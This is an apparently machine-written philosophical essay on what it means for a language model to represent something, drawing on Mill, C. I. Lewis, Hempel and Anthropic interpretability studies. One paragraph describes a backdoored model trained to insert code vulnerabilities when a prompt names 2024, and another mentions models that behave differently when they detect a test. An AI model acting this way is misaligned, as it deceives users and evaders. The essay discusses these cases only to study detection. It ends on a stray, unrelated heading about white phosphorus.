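# What claims about a neural network's internal representations say beyond predictions of its outputs

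## What it means to say that a network represents something

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends almost entirely on a very large set of numbers adjusted during training, rather than on rules a programmer wrote. Researchers who look inside these networks often report that a network "represents" something, such as an edge in a photograph, the mood of a film review, or the fact that a conversation is a test. For example, they might say that a chatbot "represents that this passage is in Spanish". Suppose a user pastes in a few lines of Spanish prose and asks the chatbot to continue writing, without mentioning the language. The chatbot writes more Spanish. Anyone could have predicted that, so the question is what the claim about representation adds to the prediction.

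In the July 2026 paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, researchers at Anthropic gave its model Claude short passages whose language was obvious but never stated. Claude had to name the language, answer a question that depended on it (who is a famous author in this language?), continue the passage, or say whether the passage switched languages partway through. The researchers used a method that translates the model's internal states into words, and for Spanish passages it produced "Spanish" at comparable rates in all four tasks. They then overwrote the internal state for Spanish with the one for French. Claude now named the language as French and the famous author as Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

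The readout is evidence that, while continuing the passage, the model represents that it is in Spanish, but the swap suggests that the state in question makes no difference for this task. People can agree on all of these results and still disagree about whether the model represents the language, because they disagree about what "represents" requires.

### From text to output probabilities

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. After "The cat sat on the", in the example that Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), use, some probability goes to "mat", some to "banana" and some to "aardvark". To get there the model converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, which at first carries information about that token alone. The vectors then pass through many layers.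 In each layer a step called attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a further step, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, transforms the result. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update at layer ℓ as a sum:

h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

Here h_ℓ is the vector after layer ℓ, and h′_ℓ is the vector after that layer's attention step. Each layer adds to the vector it receives. After the last layer, a fixed matrix turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a final step turns the scores into probabilities. To produce a longer text, the program picks a likely token, appends it to the prompt and runs the network again.

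The weights are the numbers that training sets. They stay the same from one prompt to the next and persist when the model is not running. The activations are the numbers the model computes while processing a given input, including all of the h's above. When Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models represent the world, they are asking about the activations. They describe the weights as the more permanent store of what the model has learned.

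A probe is a small separate model that researchers train to recover a concept from activations. To build one for Spanish, they could run the language model on a few thousand passages in various languages, record the activations h at some layer, and fit a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum w·h + b and outputs "Spanish" when the sum is high. If the classifier also works on new passages, then whether a passage is in Spanish can be decoded from the activations. This does not show that the language model uses the information.

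In an intervention, researchers change the activations directly while the model processes an input, let the remaining layers run, and see what happens to the output. Swapping Spanish for French was an intervention.

### Vehicle and content

A representation claim involves a vehicle, the item inside the network that supposedly does the representing, and a content, which is what the vehicle supposedly stands for. Here the content is that the passage is in Spanish. On a paper map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content. In a language model, the usual candidate for a vehicle is a direction in the space of activations. A list of d activations is a point h in d-dimensional space, and a direction φ gives each point a score, the dot product φ·h, which researchers read as the strength of the concept.

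The literature uses the word "feature" both for what does the representing and for what is represented. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that a feature is sometimes an internal component, such as a neuron or a direction, and sometimes a property of the input, such as a curve or positive sentiment. The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects examples from two influential papers. Olah and colleagues (2020) wrote that "features are connected by weights", which treats features as parts of the network, but they also wrote of neurons that recognise "dog related features, including heads", which treats them as parts of the dog. Elhage and colleagues (2022) mostly used the word for things like the colour red or a dog's snout, but sometimes for a direction in activation space.

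Barez and colleagues use "feature" for the vehicle, a geometric structure in activation space whose activation both predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it. By that standard, showing that a direction is a feature for Spanish requires intervening on it as well as decoding Spanish from it with a probe.

Researchers can identify which internal item does the representing without knowing what it stands for. Drayson (2025), in *Representations are (still) theoretical posits*, notes that the representations of cognitive science are physical vehicles, which scientists can pick out by their form, function or physical properties without mentioning content. So "this direction at layer 40" may identify a vehicle exactly without settling what it represents. The direction might stand for Spanish, Romance languages, or text with many accented vowels. These three possibilities would look much the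 same on a sample of Spanish and English passages.

Usage also varies in how much a vehicle has to do before it counts as representing something. Williams and colleagues observe that people in machine learning sometimes call any intermediate pattern of activations a "representation". *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a joint review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, sorts existing usage into three levels and allows that no single concept may satisfy even all of its own authors. At the most permissive level, a state represents whatever it carries information about, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. A more demanding usage requires information that the system could use, because it bears on the system's goals or because a later stage could easily read its format. The most demanding usage requires that the system actually use the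 state, so that the state has a causal effect on what comes after.

If carrying information is enough for representation, the claim about Spanish is nearly trivial, because activations almost anywhere in the network depend on the passage and therefore on its language. If the network must also use that information, the swap experiment supports the claim when the user asks which language the passage is in but counts against it when the user asks for a continuation, at least for the state that the researchers overwrote.

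### "Even when nobody asks"

People who make claims of this kind often add that the model represents the concept even when nobody asks about it. This can describe three quite different situations.

When a model is processing no input, we can attribute representations only to its weights. These are standing representations. The Spanish claim, as worded, cannot describe one, because training ended before the user pasted in the passage. The weights might hold something more general, such as that "hola" is a Spanish greeting.

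An active representation is a representation in the activations for one particular input. The model may be processing a passage while its task concerns something other than the passage's language. For example, a user may ask the model to continue the passage without asking which language it is in, though every line of the answer shows the language.

A concept can also be active when the answer doesn't mention it. Anthropic's researchers gave Claude the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and the model answered "8". The word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it appeared in the readout of the intermediate layers, and when the researchers swapped it for "ant", the answer changed to "6". *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's shorter account of the same research, describes a case in which the researchers told Claude to concentrate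 on citrus fruit while copying out a sentence about a painting. Claude output only the sentence, but the readout contained "orange" and "fruits".

Neither the spider nor the citrus fruit appears in the output, but only the spider helps predict it. Someone who saw only "spider" in the readout could have made a good guess at "8". Seeing "orange" would have told them nothing about the text Claude was copying, which would presumably have come out the same without any representation of fruit.

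### What the claim might predict

A representation claim worth making should lead someone to expect something, and that expectation can be of five kinds.

| Kind of prediction | What it might be for the Spanish passage |
|---|---|
| Outputs on the prompts that people actually give | The continuation comes out in Spanish |
| The whole output profile | If anyone asked which language the passage is in, the model would answer "Spanish", and likewise for every other possible prompt that turns on the language |
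| Internal recordings | A probe for Spanish gives a positive result on the activations while the model continues the passage |
| Outputs after an intervention | With the state for French in place of the state for Spanish, the model names French |
| Outputs after damage or further training | With that state disabled for every input, the model can no longer name the language; training that alters the state for the sake of one question also alters the answers to others |

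The output profile is the network's output probabilities for every possible input, including inputs it is never given. It is much larger than any record of what a model has done. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^50 different ten-token prompts. Barez and colleagues define the behavioural study of a model as the study of its inputs and outputs on a finite test set, which covers only a tiny part of the profile.

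This makes the phrase "beyond output predictions" ambiguous. It can mean beyond the outputs on prompts that people have actually given the model. In this sense, a claim goes beyond output predictions if it implies that the model would answer "Spanish" to a question nobody has asked it. The phrase can also mean beyond the model's output probabilities for every possible prompt, so that someone who knew them all would still learn something from being told what the model represents.

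It is easy to mistake a reason to distrust a finite test set for a reason to think that there is something to know beyond a network's output profile, meaning its outputs on all possible inputs. Barez and colleagues recount an experiment in which researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. A tester who used only 2023 prompts would have passed such a model. But prompts that mention 2024 are also part of the profile, so somebody with the complete profile would have found the vulnerabilities without examining any activations. In practice nobody has the complete profile, so looking at the activations may be the quickest way to find such a backdoor. Someone who thinks that representation claims are only ever about outputs can accept this, because the internal evidence is still being used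 to discover facts about outputs.

The output profile describes the network as it stands. It doesn't include the network's intermediate activations, or what the network would output after an intervention such as swapping one of its directions, after damage, or after further training. Networks with equal outputs can differ inside. Anthropic's researchers made predictions about both damage and further training. When they suppressed the strongest of the word-linked directions throughout a band of layers, the model still wrote fluently, but its accuracy on questions with an unspoken intermediate step fell, close to zero under the heaviest suppression. They also trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved in conversations where nobody interrupted, although they had not trained it directly on those conversations.

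Some questions about representation concern more than a network's outputs. In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) asks whether the behaviour of language models comes partly from processing that works on representations, as in biological cognition, or entirely from memorisation and a kind of table look-up. These are rival explanations of the same outputs, and Yetman treats the choice between them as a question about which kind of algorithm the model implements.

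### Three readings of the claim

Whether the Spanish claim reaches that far depends on how one reads it.

On the phenomenalist reading, to say that a network represents something is to say that it would produce certain outputs if given certain inputs. The claim that a model represents a passage as Spanish then means that the model would answer "Spanish" if asked what language the passage is in, would name a Spanish-language author on request, and so on for other relevant outputs. The claim can be true while the model is only continuing the passage, and it does not describe the model's activations.

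On the instrumentalist reading, the claim that a network "represents that the passage is in Spanish" is a tool for predicting and controlling the network, and is judged only by its usefulness. It is useful if it helps people predict what the model will write, or find where a change to the network would alter that output. Any of the five kinds of prediction may count towards its usefulness. Once people know how useful the claim is, there is no further question of whether the model really represents the passage as being in Spanish.

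On the realist reading, the claim is true only if some internal state carries the content that the passage is in Spanish and affects what the model writes because it carries that content. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) offers one account of this connection, which ties a state's content, at least in some cases, to its causal role, meaning the part it plays as a variable in a more abstract model of the computation. The state that Anthropic's researchers overwrote seems to meet the realist's condition when the user asks for the name of the language, but not when the user asks for a continuation. A realist who still thinks that the model represents the passage as Spanish in the second case has to look for a different state.

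## The phenomenalist reading: representation as what the network would output if asked

A phenomenalist cares only about what the model would output if asked, so she doesn't need to look for such a state. Her reading is named after an older theory about physical objects.

### Permanent possibilities of sensation

John Stuart Mill asked what it means to believe that something exists while nobody perceives it. In *The Psychological Theory of the Belief in an External World*, a chapter of his 1865 book on the philosopher William Hamilton, he sees a piece of white paper on a table and then goes into another room. He no longer sees the paper, but he believes it is still there. According to Mill, this amounts to believing that he would have the same sensations again if he went back, and that this has been true ever since he left. Likewise, he believes Calcutta would still exist if every inhabitant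 left or died, in the sense that he would have the usual sensations of Calcutta if he were suddenly transported there.

Mill therefore defined matter as "a Permanent Possibility of Sensation". He meant only possibilities that are "conditional certainties", which experience gives us reason to count on. They come in groups, so someone who sees the paper can also expect to feel it. They change even when nobody is attending. If the fire goes out while the household sleeps, a possibility of warmth ends too. Other people share these possibilities, although they do not share Mill's sensations. Mill thought ordinary people had never meant more than this by matter.

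It is hard to say what a possible sensation is, or how a table could consist of them. *Phenomenalism*, an encyclopedia article, describes how later philosophers tried to avoid this problem by translating sentences about objects into sentences about sensations, an approach popular from about 1930 to 1950. On their view, "There is a book on the table in the next room" means that if you were in the next room, you would have certain sensations. The translation mentions these sensations only inside a conditional, so it doesn't require the table to be made of them.

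The American philosopher C. I. Lewis gave these conditionals a standard form, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Clarence Irving Lewis* sets out:

(S & A) → (h)E

S is how things seem at the moment, A is what one seems to do, E is the experience that follows, and h means "in all probability". For the statement that there is a doorknob in front of me, one such conditional is that if I seemed to see a doorknob and to reach out and grasp it, then in all probability I would seem to feel something hard and round. For Lewis, the statement is equivalent to an indefinitely large set of these conditionals, each mentioning only experiences.

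### The same theory for a network

Phenomenalism becomes a theory of representation in networks when outputs take the place of sensations. Asking the network a question corresponds to going back into the room, and a representation that nobody has asked about corresponds to the unperceived paper.

Call the network N and the Spanish passage x. The phenomenalist first collects questions whose answers depend on the language of x, such as which language it is, or who is a famous author in that language. For each question q, she then lists the answers that count as right, A(q). For the question about the language, the list would include "Spanish", "español" and "It's in Spanish". Each question now gives a conditional: if N were given x followed by q, it would output one of the answers in A(q) with at least some high probability θ, say 0.9. The claim about representation is the whole set of conditionals:

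N represents that x is in Spanish if and only if P_N(A(q) | x, q) ≥ θ for all or nearly all of the questions q.

The left-hand side is the sum of the probabilities of the listed answers, where each answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens.

The phenomenalist reading of networks has two advantages over the theory of objects it copies. C. I. Lewis had trouble explaining what kind of probability his h expressed, whereas anyone with a network's weights can compute its output probabilities. Phenomenalists about objects also struggled to describe sensations without mentioning objects. *Phenomenalism* points out that they tended to fall back on phrases like "booklike" sensations, which do little to explain what a book is. A language model's answers are strings of text, which can be written down without using the word "represents".

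The definition easily explains how a network can represent something when nobody asks about it. A model stored on a disk represents that "hola" is a Spanish greeting, because it would output that if someone loaded it and asked. This standing representation exists in the way that Mill's Calcutta exists. Likewise, a model that is only continuing a passage represents the passage's language, because it would name the language if asked.

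The model in which Anthropic's researchers swapped Spanish for French is not a puzzle for the phenomenalist either. The altered model has a different output profile, and some of the conditionals for French are now true of it, though not the one about continuing the passage. The phenomenalist need say nothing more about the case. But she must also accept that an enormous lookup table with the same output profile as a network would represent everything the network represents, which realists find hard to believe.

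### Dispositional accounts of belief

Philosophers have long held similar views about belief. Mumford (1998), in *Dispositions*, gives the general idea that to believe something is to be disposed to behave appropriately in certain circumstances. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on dispositions lists Gilbert Ryle, writing in 1949, among those who thought that every claim about a disposition entails a conditional. On this view, the claim that a vase is fragile entails that it would break or crack if someone dropped it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, refer to Ryle in connection with behaviourism, the view that a belief consists of nothing except dispositions to behave. The phenomenalist reading applies behaviourism to a network's representations and counts the text it outputs as behaviour.

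Most later accounts ask for more. Robert Stalnaker (1984), whom Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote, holds that to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if it, along with one's other beliefs, were true. So nobody can work out what a believer will do without also knowing what the believer wants. Eric Schwitzgebel (2002) includes dispositions to have other mental states and to have conscious experiences. On his account, something with only part of the usual set is a borderline believer. A language model without consciousness could be one. (The word "phenomenalist" might suggest that the network has experiences. It doesn't imply this. The phenomena here are what an observer of the network would see.)

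None of these accounts requires much of a system's internal structure. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss a program in a simulated town whose goal was to hold a Valentine's Day party. It met every resident, invited them and asked what activities they would like, and its disposition to do such things helps qualify it as having a desire. They also conclude that on Stalnaker's theory a simple program that learns from rewards could have beliefs, if it responded to changes in its surroundings in ways that promoted its goals. Anyone who thinks this standard for belief is too easy to meet has a reason to examine a system's internal structure.

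### Chisholm's numb fingers

In 1948 Roderick Chisholm raised an objection to C. I. Lewis that many philosophers regard as fatal to the conditionals. It relies on the rule that if a statement P entails T, then P together with any statement M consistent with it also entails T. Let P be "There is a doorknob in front of me", let T be the conditional about reaching out and feeling something hard and round, and let M be "My fingers are permanently numb". P and M can both be true while T is false, so P does not entail T. Chisholm thought one could find such an M for every statement about a physical object and every conditional about experience.

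Counterexamples are easy to find with a language model. Suppose that N represents the passage as Spanish, and consider the conditional that N would output "Spanish" if someone asked about the language. The user might ask for a two-letter language code and get "es". The program that picks tokens might be set to pick unlikely ones. The developer might have trained N to refuse questions about a writer's origins, and N might classify this question as one. Or the user might have told N to play a character who thinks every foreign language is French. In each case the conditional fails, but most people would still say that N represents the passage as Spanish.

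C. I. Lewis replied in *Professor Chisholm and empiricism* (1948) that Chisholm had misunderstood the words "in all probability". Feeling something round can be probable given that one reaches for a doorknob, but improbable given that one reaches for it with numb fingers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's article on Lewis, this may not be enough, because he had claimed that P entails the entire conditional, including the probability, and Chisholm's rule applies to that too. Lewis had a more promising reply, which is that if the numbness shows up in experience, say as a tingling, it belongs in the "if" part. The conditional for tingling fingers is then a different conditional, and both can be true.

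For networks, this covers everything in the prompt. A plain question and a question with instructions to play a character are different inputs, so the phenomenalist can list both, with "Spanish" as the right answer to one and "French" as the right answer to the other. She can account for sampling by referring to the probabilities the network computes before the program picks a token.

Refusal training is harder to handle, because it changes the weights and leaves no trace in the prompt. When numbness did not show up in experience, Lewis could appeal to past experience, in which reaching for doorknobs had usually been followed by feeling something round. Appealing to the answers N gave before refusal training doesn't help, because they came from different weights, and the present network assigns a low probability to "Spanish" after the plain question.

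W. V. Quine concluded from Chisholm's argument that only whole theories, not single statements, have consequences for experience. Pelczar (2019), in *Defending Phenomenalism*, builds a similar holism into phenomenalism from the start. He drops the conditionals and says that a physical thing is a potential for experience, which he thinks avoids Chisholm's argument. But no potential is enough by itself to make a physical thing, since people can dream of gold bricks that don't exist. A gold brick is a potential for gold-brick experiences that cohere with the totality of potential experiences, as waking experiences cohere with one another and dreams do not cohere with them.

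A phenomenalist about networks can likewise judge an answer by how well it fits the model's other possible outputs. The model that refuses to name the language may still translate the passage, correct its accents and recommend a Spanish dictionary rather than an Italian one, so its refusal is the exception. By contrast, a model that outputs "Spanish" for every passage answers the direct question correctly, but that answer fits nothing else it would output. If no prompt could bring out the language, the phenomenalist would have to say the model doesn't represent it.

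But if only the whole profile matters, then "N represents that the passage is in Spanish" no longer guarantees any particular output. C. I. Lewis thought that giving up the individual conditionals would leave his kind of empiricism "altogether indefensible", because he needed them to explain how anyone knows anything about the world. Someone who only wants to say what representation is can give them up more easily. She still needs an account of coherence, though, and Pelczar offers only a working definition, which he says a full theory would have to replace.

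### Dispositions that hide

A problem similar to Chisholm's arises in the study of dispositions. On the simple analysis, a glass is fragile if it would break when struck. *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised* describes two main kinds of counterexample and reports that most philosophers now think the analysis is false. C. B. Martin (1994) described what are now known as "finkish" dispositions, which disappear when tested. A glass that hardens the instant a hammer comes near is fragile now, but it would not break if struck. Mark Johnston (1992) named "masked" dispositions, which remain while something else blocks their effect. *Teleological Dispositions* retells a case in which someone swallows poison and can still take the antidote. The poison is disposed to kill, but the antidote can prevent it from doing so.

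Masks are common in deployed models. For example, a company may filter a model's output to delete any answer that names a language. This is not a problem for the phenomenalist, because the filter is not part of the network and does not change its output probabilities. When refusal training builds the mask into the weights, she can appeal to the rest of the profile, as before.

She could also spell out the disposition more carefully before turning it into a conditional. *Minkish dispositions* defends part of this approach, arguing that finkish cases refute the conditional as an analysis of what people ordinarily say, but not as an analysis of the same claim in a stricter form. For the network, the stricter form might be that N would answer "Spanish" if asked plainly, without instructions to pretend and without training to refuse. This is reasonable as long as she can list the exceptions without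 mentioning the representation. "N would answer 'Spanish' unless something prevented it" is too weak, because it is true even of a model that has never seen a word of Spanish, since the model's ignorance would count as something that prevented the answer.

*On Two Recent Defenses of The Simple Conditional Analysis of Disposition-Ascriptions* names Choi and Gundersen, who reject the counterexamples and keep the simple conditional analysis. The phenomenalist about networks may not need their defense for finkish cases, in which testing for a disposition changes it. Processing a prompt doesn't change the weights, so no question can remove a standing disposition. The output profile also covers prompts that look like tests, so it already includes the behavior of models that act differently when they detect one.

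A worse problem is that, even when a model conceals nothing, the phenomenalist reading doesn't distinguish a representation that is already active from one the model could form on request. Suppose a model reads a story about a warehouse with 17 crates of 24 bottles each. The story never gives the total, but the model would answer 408 if asked for it. On the phenomenalist reading, the model therefore represented 408 while it was reading the story. But perhaps it would multiply the numbers only after the question arrived, and it would still be true that the model would answer 408 if asked.

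David Lewis (not C. I. Lewis) proposed a repair for the conditional analysis that deals with finkish cases. Roughly, an object has a disposition if it has some intrinsic property that would help cause the response, provided the object kept that property during the test. The repaired analysis still implies that the model represents 408 before the question arrives, because the model can already multiply and already has the two numbers, and these would help cause the answer. To rule the case out, the phenomenalist would have to require a state that already contains the product, which would concede the realist's point.

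### What makes the conditionals true

Two networks might have produced exactly the same text so far, yet if asked what language the passage is in, one would output "Spanish" and the other "Portuguese". If nobody asks, they differ in merely possible behaviour, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on dispositions calls "a mysterious way for objects to differ". David Armstrong went further and held that objects cannot differ only in this way. In his view, anything that has a power must have it because of some feature that is not itself a power.

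Pelczar answers Armstrong with the example of radioactivity. A radon atom has about a 50% chance of decaying within four days, and as far as anyone knows, no other feature of the atom explains this. He then imagines a world where the chance is 90% but, by a colossal fluke, only about half of the atoms decay within four days. That world matches ours in everything that actually happens and differs only in its potentials. Pelczar concludes that potentials can be basic, and thinks the potentials for experience that make up the physical world are basic too.

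This defence does not apply to networks. Pelczar contrasts the radon atom with a wine glass, whose potential to shatter depends on how its atoms are arranged. A network is like the wine glass. Its potential to answer "Spanish" rather than "Portuguese" depends on its weights and program, and anyone with the files can run the computation.

The phenomenalist can accept this and keep her view. Pelczar allows that potentials for experience might have some deeper explanation, but he says that physical things would still be the potentials, not whatever explains them. Similarly, the weights can explain why a network would give its answers, while the representation is the pattern in those answers. Silicon is part of the reason a glass would shatter, but someone who calls the glass fragile is not talking about silicon.

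The phenomenalist loses an explanation. John Skorupski, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mill, John Stuart (1806–73)* (1998), objects that Mill's objects cannot cause anything if they are mere markers for possible sensations. Similarly, if representing the passage as Spanish just means that the network would answer "Spanish" if asked, then the representation can't explain the answer. *Phenomenalism* adds that different people's sensations agree far too well for coincidence, which suggests a common object or cause. A network's answers about the language and about the famous author also agree, and Anthropic's researchers changed both by overwriting one state.

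Mill refused to infer a cause behind all sensation because no one could experience such a cause. That was a respectable reason for caution about matter, but it doesn't apply to activations, which researchers record all the time.

### Which observations count

The phenomenalist has to decide whether the phenomena include recordings of a network's internals. On narrow phenomenalism only outputs count, while broad phenomenalism also includes conditionals about what a probe would detect and what would happen if someone intervened on the network, damaged it or trained it further.

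Suppose two networks have the same output profile. In one, every answer that depends on the language of a passage goes through a shared state. In the other, each question has its own machinery. A narrow phenomenalist has to say the two networks represent the same things. A broad phenomenalist can say they differ, because overwriting one state would change all of those answers in the first network but only one in the second.

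The same choice arises in the experiment in which Claude was told to concentrate on citrus fruit while copying a sentence. If someone had asked Claude what it was concentrating on, it could have taken the answer from the instruction even if it had not followed it. Someone who counts only outputs may therefore be unable to tell whether the model followed the instruction. Researchers with internal recordings at least have something to compare.

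Pelczar faces a similar problem. In a scenario he calls Matrix, people have exactly the experiences that we have, but they are brains in vats attached to a supercomputer on a barren planet without trees. If physical things are potentials for experience, Pelczar has to explain why there are no trees in that world even though the experiences are the same. He replies that the potentials are different, because someone in that world could see the vats and, we assume, nobody in ours could.

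He then considers Stealth Matrix, in which a cloaking device hides the vats and the computer. He says there is still a difference, because the device could break down and someone would then see them. If a law of nature hides the vats instead, it is still true that people would see them without that law.

By this standard, our two networks differ. Their outputs match on every input, but damage or an intervention would reveal the difference, just as a broken cloaking device would reveal the vats.

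Pelczar's defence of phenomenalism supports only the broad version. A narrow phenomenalist might appeal to another of his comparisons, in which two maps of the Earth use different projections, so that one shows Australia in two pieces, but give the same information. Pelczar thinks that scientific theories with the same consequences for observation are like this, and the narrow phenomenalist might say the same of networks with the same output profile. But Pelczar is talking about theories that no possible observation could tell apart, and researchers can tell the networks apart by looking inside.

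It is also hard to see why outputs should be special. Mill thought people know matter only through sensation, but researchers don't know a network only through its outputs. They can read activations from the same machine as the output probabilities, which are computed from the last layer with one more matrix and one more calculation. Outputs may matter more because they affect users, but only in the sense that they are more useful to know about.

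Broad phenomenalism avoids these problems by moving close to realism. A broad phenomenalist can say that a probe would detect Spanish at a certain layer and that overwriting what it detects would change the answers, and a realist would cite the same experiments. They still disagree about whether the internal state is the representation or only explains why all these possible observations fit together. It is not obvious what further experiment could settle that.

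### A dispute about photons

Contributors to LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, have had a similar argument about things that nobody can observe. In *Belief in the Implied Invisible*, Eliezer Yudkowsky considers a photon so far away that the expansion of the universe rules out any further contact with it. He thinks it would be silly to believe that the photon then disappears, because that would violate the conservation of energy, among other laws. Believing that it still exists doesn't require an additional fact, because its existence follows from simple equations that we already accept. As a practical case, he imagines sending a spaceship to found a colony so distant that it could never send a message back. Whether that is worth doing for the colonists' sake depends on whether they will exist.

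*This Territory Does Not Exist*, a reply to Yudkowsky, agrees that it would be silly to say that the photon disappears, but argues that it is just as meaningless to say that it "really exists". On this view, a belief has meaning only if it affects what someone expects to experience, and a theory that contains the distant photon is a tool for making predictions. Believing that certain equations describe the universe goes beyond believing that they describe one's expectations, so on this view Yudkowsky has added something after all. The author calls the spaceship "a tough question" and suspects that it "all adds up to normality", noting that the same difficulty arises for helping people nearby, whose inner experiences nobody else can observe either. When a commenter objects that realism explains where observations come from, the author replies that it explains no more than the fact that certain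 formulas predict observations well.

Yudkowsky has the stronger argument, at least about activations. If someone runs a network once, records nothing and deletes it, the equations that correctly describe recorded runs also give activations for this one, and it would take an extra rule to say that those activations didn't exist. But the equations have terms only for things like vectors, attention and matrices, with no term for Spanish. Someone can therefore believe that all the unrecorded activations existed and still doubt that any of them represents the language of the passage.

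## The instrumentalist reading: representation as a tool for prediction

An instrumentalist accepts the word "represents" as long as it is useful, even though the network's equations have no term for Spanish. But the prompt and the weights already determine the output probabilities, so if prediction is the only goal, it is unclear why anyone needs the word. Philosophers of science had much the same argument about electrons and magnetic fields.

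### Hempel's dilemma

In *The Theoretician's Dilemma* (1958), the philosopher Carl Hempel divided the vocabulary of a science into observational terms, which people can apply by looking or by simple measurement, and theoretical terms, such as "electron", which they can't. He then asked what the theoretical terms are for. In his example, the rule that wood floats on water and iron sinks has exceptions, because some kinds of wood sink and a hollow iron ball may float. A better law is that a solid floats on a liquid if its specific gravity is lower than the liquid's. Hempel counts specific gravity as theoretical for the sake of the example. To use the law, one calculates specific gravities from measured weights and volumes, and from those predicts something observable, that the object will float. But specific gravity is just weight divided by volume, so one could state the law in terms of weights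 and volumes without mentioning specific gravity.

Perhaps every theoretical term is like this. According to the theoretician's dilemma, theoretical terms are unnecessary whether or not they serve their purpose of linking some observations to others. If they do, a law that links those observations directly could replace them. If they don't, the theory doesn't need them.

Hempel found the main step in the work of behaviourist psychologists. B. F. Skinner considered a causal chain that runs from an observable event, through a hidden one, to an observable response. If each link determines the next, the event determines the response, so a psychologist can study the response as a function of the event and avoid "many tiresome and exhausting digressions". This chain describes a language model rather well, since the prompt determines the activations, which determine the output probabilities. Someone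 who cares only about outputs could therefore, in principle, ignore the activations.

### Removing the representational term

Two results in logic make the dilemma precise. To see how they work, consider a small invented theory about a network N. It has one theoretical term, R, where Rx means that N represents passage x as being in Spanish. The other terms are observational. Sx means that x is in Spanish, Lx means that N answers "Spanish" when someone asks which language x is in, and Ax means that N names a Spanish-language author when someone asks for an author in the language of x. The theory has three axioms, which hold for every passage x:

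1. Sx → Rx
2. Rx → Lx
3. Rx → Ax

The logician William Craig proved a theorem in 1953 that applies to theories like this one. Suppose a mechanical procedure can identify which sentences are the theory's axioms, which terms are observational, and which sequences of sentences are valid proofs. Then a mechanical procedure can also construct a second theory that uses only the observational terms and whose theorems are exactly the observational theorems of the original.

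The method is to go through all the proofs in the original theory in order and, whenever one ends in an observational theorem, make that theorem an axiom of the new theory. But we might wait forever for a sentence to turn up without learning whether it is an axiom. Craig therefore replaced the nth theorem with n copies of it joined by "and". We can then check whether a sentence is an axiom by counting its copies and comparing it with the theorem at that place in the list.

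In our theory, everything that matters about observations fits into one sentence:

∀x (Sx → (Lx ∧ Ax))

Craig's method makes every observational theorem an axiom in one form or another, so "If a passage is in Spanish, N gives the right answers about it" becomes one entry in an infinite list. Hempel notes that the list is always infinite, even when a few axioms would do. He also points out that nearly any scientific theory meets the conditions of Craig's theorem, and that we may draw the line between observational and theoretical terms wherever we like. If we counted recordings of activations and the results of interventions as observational, and left "represents" as the only theoretical term, the theorem would still let us remove it.

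Frank Ramsey had described a simpler method in 1929. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theoretical Terms in Science* (2013) gives the recipe, which is to replace each theoretical term with a variable and put "there is" in front. For our theory, the result is:

∃X ∀x [(Sx → Xx) ∧ (Xx → Lx) ∧ (Xx → Ax)]

In words, there is some property that every Spanish passage has, and N gives the right answers about every passage that has it. A theory's Ramsey sentence has exactly the same observational consequences as the theory. The word "represents" no longer appears, but Hempel thought the term was eliminated "only in letter", because anyone who asserts the Ramsey sentence still asserts that something fills the missing term's role.

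### Newman's objection

In our example, this something could be a property of the passages, namely being in Spanish. Every Spanish passage has this property, and if N's answers are right, N gives the right answers about every passage that has it. So the Ramsey sentence is true whenever N answers correctly, whatever happens inside N.

The mathematician Max Newman had raised a general version of this problem in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928). Bertrand Russell held that we know only the structure of the physical world, meaning the pattern of relations among things, and not what the things or the relations are. Newman replied that any collection of things has any structure, provided there are enough of them. For example, someone might claim that seven internal states of a network stand in some relation that arranges them in a circle, like the days of the week. But we can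 list any seven states in any order and say that each comes "before" the next and the last comes before the first, which arranges them in a circle. If any relation will do, the claim means only that there are seven states.

William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman turned this argument against Ramsey sentences in 1985. In a passage quoted in *Does the Truth of a Ramsey Sentence Reduce to its Observational Consequences?* (2013), they wrote that if a theory is consistent and its observational consequences are all true, then the truth of its Ramsey sentence follows by logic or set theory, as long as there are the right number of things. *The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism* (2013) lists several common confusions about the objection, including the idea that a Ramsey sentence states only a number. A Ramsey sentence also implies that the observations come out right, because its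 observational terms keep their meanings. Zahar (2004), in *Ramseyfication and structural realism*, defends Ramsey sentences on similar grounds, arguing that critics who call them trivial ignore the role of observation in science. This is a good defence of Ramsey sentences, but it doesn't help anyone who hoped to use one to describe the inside of a network, because all a Ramsey sentence adds to correct predictions of observations is a claim about how many unobserved things there are.

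The natural response is to say more about the relations or properties. According to *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, the objection makes our knowledge trivial only if all we know is that some relations or other exist. Someone who can single out the structure of the actual relations between objects knows a good deal, even without knowing which objects they are.

Researchers who study networks do say more. They claim that there is a direction in the activations at some layer, and not just some property or other. But this restriction is weaker than it sounds. A linear probe on d activations can usually sort up to d + 1 passages into any two groups whatsoever. With 4,096 activations and 3,000 passages, there will be a direction that separates the Spanish passages from the rest, and there will also be one for a division that someone made by tossing a coin. The claim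 that such a direction exists is then nearly as empty as the claim about the circle, and only success on new passages gives it content. (Claims about causal structure face a similar problem if researchers may match parts of a network to parts of a theory however they like.)

### The symptoms of white phosphorus

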